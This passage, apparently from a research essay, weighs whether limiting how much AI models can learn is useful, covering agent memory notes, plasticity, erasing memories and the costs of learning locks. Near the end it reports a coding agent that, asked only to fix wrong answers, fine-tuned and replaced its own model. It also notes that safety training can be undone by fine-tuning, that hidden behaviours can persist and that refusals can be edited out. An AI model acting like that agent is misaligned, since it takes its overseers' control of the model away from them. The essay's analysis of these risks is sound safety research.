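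Nearly all of that success depended on knowledge the weights did not contain. The models did worst on tasks such as working out a law from experimental data, where they averaged 11.8%. These scores date from early 2026, and newer models may do much better.

### Stored notes

A model loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent a searchable store where it wrote a short rule after each conversation with a simulated bank customer. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. With Mistral Large as the model, it succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With those corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 39.7% of the time instead of 24.8%.

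The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The agent also repeated the same tasks after seeing the answers, so the larger gains mainly show that it could save and reuse solutions.

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) used a harder test, in which frozen models played chess against a program. After every 16 games, each model reviewed them and revised its notes, strategies and Python tools. It started each game with only these files, and the researchers scored it on games it never reviewed. Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. On a small Go board, it rose from 20% to 80%. Several other models hardly improved at chess, and a few got worse.

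The experiment doesn't distinguish between what the models learned by playing and what they gained from the computing power their tools used. A model that wrote a program to search for good moves would play better even if it had learned nothing from its losses.

In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) tried to measure how much of an agent's improvement depends on information about its mistakes. A larger model wrote notes for a 9-billion-parameter agent, either after reading the agent's mistakes or by trying different notes without that information and keeping those that scored best. The agent made 70.3% of isolated customer-service decisions correctly without notes, 76.8% with notes from the blind search, and 80.9% with notes based on its mistakes. About 60% of the improvement therefore needed no information about what had gone wrong. In full conversations,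 the notes brought no clear benefit. The agent succeeded in 82.9% of them without notes and 81.6% with notes.

### Better software, longer work and outside help

The software around a model, often called its harness, writes the model's prompts, runs its tools and controls what information it receives next. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic search in which a coding agent reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness. Such a search can produce a usable harness within a few hours. On TerminalBench-2, a set of command-line tasks, the new harness with Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed a strong hand-designed agent.

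A model can also do better simply by working for longer. At the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger token budgets than testers usually allow:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
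| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The models could submit many answers, and the researchers counted the best one. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

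Finally, a model can get help from a stronger one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that its small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 41.2% when it could consult the larger Opus. An adviser raised the mid-sized Sonnet's score on a programming test by only 2.7 points. Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, also lists Claude Fable 5.2 as an adviser. A system built on an old frozen model can therefore improve whenever a better adviser comes out.

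### Ability that was already there

Some of these gains are new learning, and others only make better use of ability the model already had. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tell them apart by letting a model try each task many times. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

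Suppose better software raises $p$ from 5% to 50%. The gain is 45 points on a single attempt but less than 4 points over 64 attempts, because the model could already do the task unreliably and, with the old software, would have succeeded at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time.

On LawBench, where a model has to predict the criminal charges in a case, better software mostly helped GPT-OSS-20B succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 25.1 points, and 21.0 of those came from such tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53% to 56%.

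Another case involved a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require finding and combining several articles. This one depended on an article about the film producer George Litto. The old software used its second search to repeat the question and never found the article in 128 attempts. The new software searched for a name it had just found, reached the article 125 times and led to a correct answer 122 times. The model received new information, but it must already have been able to read the article and answer the question. So even 128 failures don't show that the weights lack an ability, because different software might let the model use it.

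A ceiling on learning does not limit abilities the model already has. If testers use weak software or a small token budget, they may record a level well below what the model can reach, and the ceiling will not keep the model at that level. McFadyen and colleagues warn that fixed-budget tests may increasingly understate what newer models can do.

Fixed weights still limit a system, at least in these experiments. Kim and colleagues examined 40 versions of the software for Qwen3-8B, and none did as well on hard HotpotQA questions as the larger Qwen3-32B with ordinary software. When they repeated the search with more emphasis on hard questions, the model succeeded more often per attempt, but the share of questions it solved at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73%, compared with 78% for the larger model.

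### Plasticity of a whole agent

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity for a whole agent as the influence of its observations on its actions. They treat an agent as any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule of the same kind that produces observations. The plasticity of an agent $\lambda$ over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ is

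$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,\mathcal{E}) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \mathbb{I}(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})$$

where $O_{a:b}$ is the observations from step $a$ to step $b$ and $A_{c:d}$ is the actions from step $c$ to step $d$. If each observation arrives just before the action with the same number, the quantity on the right is

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d}) = \sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} \mathbb{I}\big(O_{a:\min(b,i)};\,A_i \mid O_{1:a-1},A_{1:i-1}\big)$$

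Each term is the number of bits by which the observations in the window reduce uncertainty about one action, given the earlier actions and the observations before the window. The defined quantity is the sum of these terms in the environment where that sum is largest.

Suppose an agent sees ten fair coin tosses and names each result. Each answer has one bit of uncertainty for anyone who hasn't seen the toss, and seeing the toss removes it. The agent's plasticity is therefore 10 bits, the most that ten two-way choices allow. An agent that always answers "heads" has a plasticity of zero. The first agent could be a fixed table with two entries, so an agent can have the maximum plasticity in this sense without any weights to train.

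The same holds over longer periods if the agent keeps notes. Suppose a frozen model sees a coin toss on Monday and has to name the result on Tuesday, in a new conversation. Without notes, Monday's observation can't affect Tuesday's answer, so plasticity between the two windows is zero. If the agent includes a file where the model writes down the result, plasticity is one bit.

Abel and colleagues also suggest measuring how much observations influence an agent's internal parameters instead of its actions. By that measure, a model with frozen weights has no plasticity. A limit on learning applies to the parameters, but the people affected by the system care about its actions.

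This definition measures influence rather than improvement, so an agent that picks up bad habits also counts as plastic. It also gives every agent a plasticity of zero in a deterministic environment, where the agent's own actions fully determine what it observes. For example, someone who learns a language from a fixed book would have zero plasticity relative to that book, because the text could not have been different. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on the definition for one agent in one environment.

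Empowerment is the reverse influence, from an agent's actions to its later observations. Abel and colleagues prove that, for one agent in one environment and over the same two windows,

$$\text{plasticity} + \text{empowerment} \le \min\{N_O\log|\mathcal{O}|,\ N_A\log|\mathcal{A}|\}$$

where $N_O$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of observations and actions in the windows, and $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions. All the information that the two sequences share must have flowed in one direction or the other, and they can't share more than either can carry. The agent that names coin tosses uses the full 10 bits for plasticity, so its answers can't affect the coin.

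Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so everything the mouse sees is new information. The lever gains control over the light along the row until, at the other end, it controls the light completely and the mouse learns from the light only what it has just done. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and also learns something new from it.

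An agent can have little plasticity and little control, so the trade-off does not imply that reducing one increases the other. An agent can also alternate between high plasticity and high control, because the limit applies only when both are measured over matching windows. The limit rarely constrains language models much, since 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16,600 bits. A language model can therefore take in a great deal and still have a large effect on its surroundings.

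### Does lost trainability harm learning from the prompt?

Nobody appears to have measured both learning through training and learning from prompts in the same damaged network. In some cases, though, we can infer the effect on learning from prompts from how the damage works. Weight growth in a normalised layer slows training but doesn't change the network's output for any prompt, so the network learns from prompts exactly as well as before. The same is true of SpecDef and any other lock that leaves a model's outputs unchanged.

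Other kinds of damage could harm both learning through training and learning from examples in a prompt. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found lazy attention heads in models that had lost plasticity, and such heads can't pick out the one example in a prompt that matters. But the researchers tested those models by training them, not by giving them examples in a prompt.

*Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this question. An ordinary network lost plasticity on a long series of prediction tasks, but a small transformer, given the 100 most recent examples as part of its input, kept improving over 1,000 tasks. It also kept improving over 7,000 tasks with scrambled digits. The researchers suspect that in-context learning explains this, but say they have no decisive evidence. Since the transformer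 never lost its plasticity, the experiment can't show whether in-context learning survives that loss.

Long training can change how much a network relies on its prompt. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small model that first learned to use the examples in its prompt and later relied more on information stored in its weights. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found that the shift can go in either direction, depending on the task. These changes in strategy don't show that the network had become harder to train.

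Early examples in a prompt can also hinder learning from later ones, without any damage to the weights. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave transformers examples of straight lines followed by examples of curves. The more lines came first, the worse the models predicted the curves. This resembles the primacy bias, except that a fresh prompt removes the effect.

### Can notes be erased and inspected?

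One reason to limit the weights anyway is that learning elsewhere may be easier to control. A prompt has a maximum length, and people can read a system's notes and delete them, which should return the system to the state that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a developer can delete a harmful retrieved document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that notes can greatly improve a system but leave the model no more competent without them.

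The limit on prompt length is a weak protection, because memory systems keep their notes outside the prompt and load only the relevant ones. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, the software replaced earlier work with a summary whenever the prompt passed 130,000 tokens, so a model could continue for millions of tokens. The limit still matters for tasks that need many details at once. But prompts in *CL-bench* averaged only about 10,000 tokens and models failed most of the tasks, so the main difficulty at that length was using the material rather than fitting it into the prompt.

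Erasing one item from an agent's memory is hard because agents write new notes based on old ones. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets word for word into other memories, where they would survive deletion of the original message. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record made no difference, and the information still appeared in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cache.

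The first paper's remedy is to encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from. The second paper's remedy left no leaks and recomputed only about a ninth as many tokens as a full reset. A full reset also works, if the operator can accept losing everything the system has learned. A system that has kept learning in its weights can be reset only if someone saved the earlier weights.

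Another problem is that one system's notes can be copied to another. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose by 6.6 points when it read Mistral Large's notes. Once a second system has the notes, erasing them from the first does not remove what the first system learned.

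A clearer advantage of storing what a system learns outside its weights is that people can inspect it. When Kim and colleagues reused their LawBench software to sort bank customers' questions, it sometimes gave two answers where the test allowed one. They read the code and found that it chose a format meant for cases with several criminal charges. Nobody could find such a fault by reading a table of weights. But inspection only helps if people do it, and in Tablan and colleagues' experiments the memory system merged, removed and rewrote notes without human review.

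The company that runs CodeBot could read its notes, wipe them regularly and limit its token budget. It couldn't do this for a model with open weights, because whoever downloads the model also controls the notes, the software and the budget. A ceiling might still keep that person from training a skill into the weights, which could matter for the hardest tasks. It would do less to stop them from giving the model precise facts, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use the missing knowledge as soon as a prompt supplied it.

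## What would a ceiling cost in usefulness and safety?

Most people who fine-tune models have harmless reasons, and a general limit on learning makes fine-tuning harder for them as well as for attackers. It also hinders developers who want to correct a fault in a model.

### What users and developers would pay

Fine-tuning is cheap compared with building a model. Hugging Face's *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the computing cost at around $10 million for training from scratch and around $10,000 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning service Tinker raised its price for training Qwen3-8B to $0.44 per million tokens in July 2026 (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). At that price, a clinic could train the model on 10 million tokens of its own notes for $4.40. If a lock multiplied the compute by 6.4, as estimated for DLR-Lock on Wikipedia articles, the clinic would pay about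 $28, which would hardly stop anyone.

The added cost would be much greater for large adaptations. The developers of Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on another 200 billion tokens, then on instructions in English and Southeast Asian languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for this, which would cost roughly $150,000 at $2 an hour. The same factor of 6.4 would raise the cost to nearly $1 million. Users can sometimes put new facts in a prompt instead of training the model, but that is unlikely to work for a language the model handles very poorly.

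A developer whose model could no longer learn would have to pretrain a new one to update its knowledge, which takes much longer than revising an existing model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, and all the later stages together took about nine.

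The most expensive models cost far more. Epoch AI estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* put the costliest training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. These figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most of that spending goes on other computing, such as experiments. A developer could skip most of those experiments by repeating a known training recipe with newer text, but not if it changed the recipe.

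Developers can avoid most of this extra compute by keeping an unlocked copy. SpecDef and DLR-Lock both start from a finished, ordinary model, so the developer can update that model and lock the new version. Locking with SpecDef takes seconds. Making a DLR-Lock took about 42 times as much compute as one fine-tuning run on Wikipedia articles, so an update of that size followed by relocking would take about 43 times as much compute as the update alone. Anyone who had adapted the old locked version would also have to adapt the new one, again using extra compute.

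Ordinary loss of plasticity is less convenient, because the long training that causes it also changes what the model knows. The developer would have to go back to an earlier copy, update it and repeat the long training.

### Correcting a model that resists training

Suppose a developer publishes a model and later finds that it gives dangerous advice about drug doses. The usual fix is to train it on better answers. O'Brien and colleagues quote a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once people can download it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who keeps the old one has to retrain it themselves, and a ceiling would make that harder.

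There is a little direct evidence that less plastic models are also harder to make safe. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 300 and 2,000 examples of safe behaviour. They used another model to rate how harmful the answers to 100 harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Models pretrained with stronger weight decay, which had learned other tasks better, also gave less harmful answers. But this was a single safety task, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters.

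Other studies offer less direct evidence. Springer and colleagues found overtraining when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset meant to teach models to be helpful and harmless. However, they measured instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, not safety. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models safer, but Liu and colleagues tested its effect on overtrained models only in mathematics and customer service. DLR-Lock slowed the teaching of harmful answers less than the teaching of instruction following in the smallest model and slightly more in the largest, so it doesn't reliably favour the person doing the repair.

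Even ordinary models resist some corrections. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back towards what it learned in pretraining, because it saw so much more text there. They treat training as a form of data compression and derive a rule that holds up to a constant factor:

$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta_2$$

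Here $|\mathcal{D}_1|$ and $|\mathcal{D}_2|$ are the amounts of pretraining and safety data, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure how much the model's fit to each worsens when it trains on a little new data. With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 300 million of safety training, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats the model as if it had compressed all the data together, regardless of order, and assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, so the exact ratio is not a reliable prediction for real models.

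They tested the idea in two ways. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. The later copies had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to a good deal (0.2268 against 0.3229). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two directions used different training text, and the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

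The other experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but lost that safety faster when trained on the unsafe ones. The decline slowed as a model approached its pretrained behaviour. In further tests, this rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

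In a fast rebound, a little training changes the model a lot, so the rebound is not a loss of plasticity. The difficulty for a ceiling is that correcting a model may take much more training than undoing the correction. Suppose the correction takes 10,000 examples and undoing it takes 100. If a lock makes all training take 6.4 times as much work, the developer needs the equivalent of 64,000 examples to correct the model, while an attacker needs the equivalent of only 640 to undo the correction.

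*Language Models Resist Alignment* treats all new data alike. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) looks at individual training examples and finds that most of the reversion comes from those with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ sharply from the answers it is meant to learn. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could leave those examples out and protect the safety training without any ceiling. But the model may also learn the most from those examples, so customers could lose some of the improvement they are paying for.

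Being able to train a model doesn't guarantee that training will correct it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that as few as ten adversarial examples can undo safety training, and that hidden behaviours planted by researchers have survived several kinds of safety training. It argues for building safety in during pretraining instead. If that worked well, the model would need fewer corrections later, so a ceiling would do less harm.

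Developers may also be able to correct some faults without training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a training-free safety patch for open models that have lost safety through fine-tuning. Such repairs are plausible because a single direction in a model's internal activity can largely control whether it refuses a request, as *Beyond Safe Data* also notes. But anyone with the weights can edit that direction too, so a ceiling on training would not stop them from removing the model's refusals.

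### General and selective ceilings

A selective ceiling blocks learning in only one subject, which leaves most users unaffected and lets the developer correct faults elsewhere in the model. Data filtering, DETER and BECON are all meant to create this kind of ceiling. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a release in which users can train most of the weights while the developer protects a small, safety-critical set. The developer might freeze those weights, encrypt them or entangle them with the rest of the network. Freezing offers little protection in a published file, because anyone who has the file can choose which weights to train. Encryption could protect them better, but only if people could run the model without seeing the protected weights.

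Selective methods applied to finished models have a poor record so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the best of them, and that researchers still need a way to remove harmful abilities without degrading harmless ones. These methods may fail partly because fine-tuning rarely removes an ability. Samyak Jain and colleagues, whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, found that it usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the ability, which further fine-tuning can quickly strip away. Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining avoids this problem.

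It is also hard to limit a model in one subject without affecting others. Both filtering out medical text and training against it made models worse at biology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's safety training and its abilities are not stored in separate weights.

Training on a permitted subject can also change a model's behaviour on other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated this test using more than a million answers. The effect appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent in only two of 12 open models, and mainly in the largest. It also appeared late in training, after the models had mastered the coding task. So subjects seem to stay fairly separate in most of these models during short training. But the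 person doing the fine-tuning chooses when to stop, and the separation may be weaker in the large models that matter most.

Even if dangerous subjects could be perfectly separated from others inside the network, some legitimate work would require training on them. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need to train a model on the same papers as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. A selective ceiling would spare most other users but still hinder that laboratory. The developer could verify the laboratory's identity and give it an unlocked copy, but would then depend on controlling access, which the ceiling was supposed to make less necessary.

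One advantage of a general ceiling is that it would slow the learning of even a skill that nobody had thought to block. To use a selective method, a developer must know which subject is dangerous and usually needs examples of it.

### Freezing the weights instead

Freezing a model's weights requires no new technique, since the developer only has to stop training. It stops all learning in the weights, adds no expense and doesn't harm the model's abilities. The developer can also unfreeze the weights at any time to correct a fault. An induced ceiling is therefore useful only if someone else might train the model or the developer wants it to keep learning.

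If users can reach a closed model only through an interface, they can't change its weights, so freezing them is enough. If the company also sells fine-tuning, it can inspect the data, limit the number of steps and test each customised model before the customer gets it. A selective method might help with harmful examples that the inspection misses. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of this situation, BECON greatly reduced harmful answers while leaving the model able to learn mathematics. A general ceiling would mainly make the service less useful to customers, who pay to teach the model something.

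A developer can't freeze published weights, so the realistic alternative to a lock is to keep them private and sell or give access through an interface. This gives the developer far more control than any known lock. But Sakamoto and colleagues list several benefits of open weights, including the freedom to run a model on any hardware, to inspect and audit it, and to reuse its weights as a checkpoint. They argue that DLR-Lock restricts only fine-tuning, which slightly understates the restriction, because people who reuse weights as a checkpoint usually go on to train the model. A lock still preserves much of what people want from open weights, so a built-in ceiling has the most to offer when weights are published, even though attackers then have unlimited time and as many copies as they want.

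An agent meant to learn in deployment loses its purpose if its weights are frozen and it has no other way to store what it learns. If CodeBot's training ended in January, it wouldn't know about a software library released in March, and it might repeat a mistake that a user had corrected a hundred times. A ceiling would have to let CodeBot learn the library without gradually refusing less. But if ten examples can undo safety training, losing a refusal probably takes much less training than learning a library. A general slowdown strong enough to preserve the refusals would therefore also keep CodeBot from learning the library.

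CodeBot's developer runs the updates, so it has more precise controls. It could limit how far the weights move, test each update before releasing it, and return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Or it could freeze the weights and let CodeBot keep notes instead.

A ceiling wouldn't stop an AI system from helping to build its successor, because writing code doesn't require any change to the weights of the model that writes it. Walsh (2026), in *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*, reports that AI has written 80% of the codebase for Anthropic's Claude. The successor would have the old model's ceiling only if its developers started from the old weights, and they could pretrain new ones. A ceiling is more relevant if a system retrains itself. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent was asked only to fix an application's wrong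 answers. It fine-tuned and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent. Removing the agent's access to the weights would also prevent this, as would requiring a person to approve every new model, and both rules would cover a successor too.

### A limit that travels with the weights

The best argument for a built-in ceiling is that it stays in place when someone copies the model. After a theft or leak, the company's access controls, monitoring and rules no longer apply, and anyone with the file can train weights that the company had kept frozen. The ceiling would still slow that training, even if nobody noticed the theft or agreed on a response. The delay could be valuable if it gave governments and other developers time to prepare.

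This argument assumes that the thief gets a locked copy. A company that keeps an unlocked copy for making corrections has to protect that one too. It could store the unlocked copy offline and put only locked copies on the many machines that serve customers, where there are more opportunities for theft. The company would then have to accept DLR-Lock's slower responses or use SpecDef, which an informed thief could easily reverse.

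If a stolen model can already help someone build a weapon, the thief doesn't need to train it further. A ceiling on learning is most useful for a model that is fairly safe as it stands but would become dangerous with modest further training.

### Who the limit stops

The best argument against a ceiling is that it restricts ordinary users more than well-funded opponents. *Gradient Immunity* concedes that an attacker with much greater resources could train or repurpose a separate model instead. Even without a separate model, an opponent with many uses for the locked one needs fewer resources to get around the lock than someone with only one use.

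If an ordinary fine-tuning run takes 1 unit of compute, recovering an unlocked Qwen3-0.6B from DLR-Lock takes about 50. Someone with a single job would use less compute by fine-tuning the locked model, which takes 6.4 units. Ten jobs would take 64 units on the locked model but only 60 with recovery, 50 to unlock it and 10 for the jobs, and the saving grows with every further job. Harmless users could share a recovered model to save compute, but then attackers could use it as well. Attackers would ignore a licence that prohibits recovery, while a hospital would probably obey it and keep fine-tuning the locked model.

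Harmless users also far outnumber attackers. Suppose 10,000 groups each want to spend $1,000 on adapting a model, and ten of them mean harm. If the price rises to $6,400 and everyone pays, the harmless groups spend about $54 million more in total and the attackers $54,000 more. Some groups would instead give up and lose whatever the adapted model would have been worth to them. The lock could still be worthwhile, because a single attack could do more than $54 million of damage, but only if it changes what attackers do. An extra $5,400 would not deter a state or a well-funded criminal group.

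The added cost might deter someone with very little money, but harmful fine-tuning often takes little training. A run of 300 million tokens, the length of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, would cost $132 at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B. The same factor of 6.4 would raise that to about $845, which many individuals could still afford. It would add more than $800,000 to the costs of the Southeast Asian model's developers.
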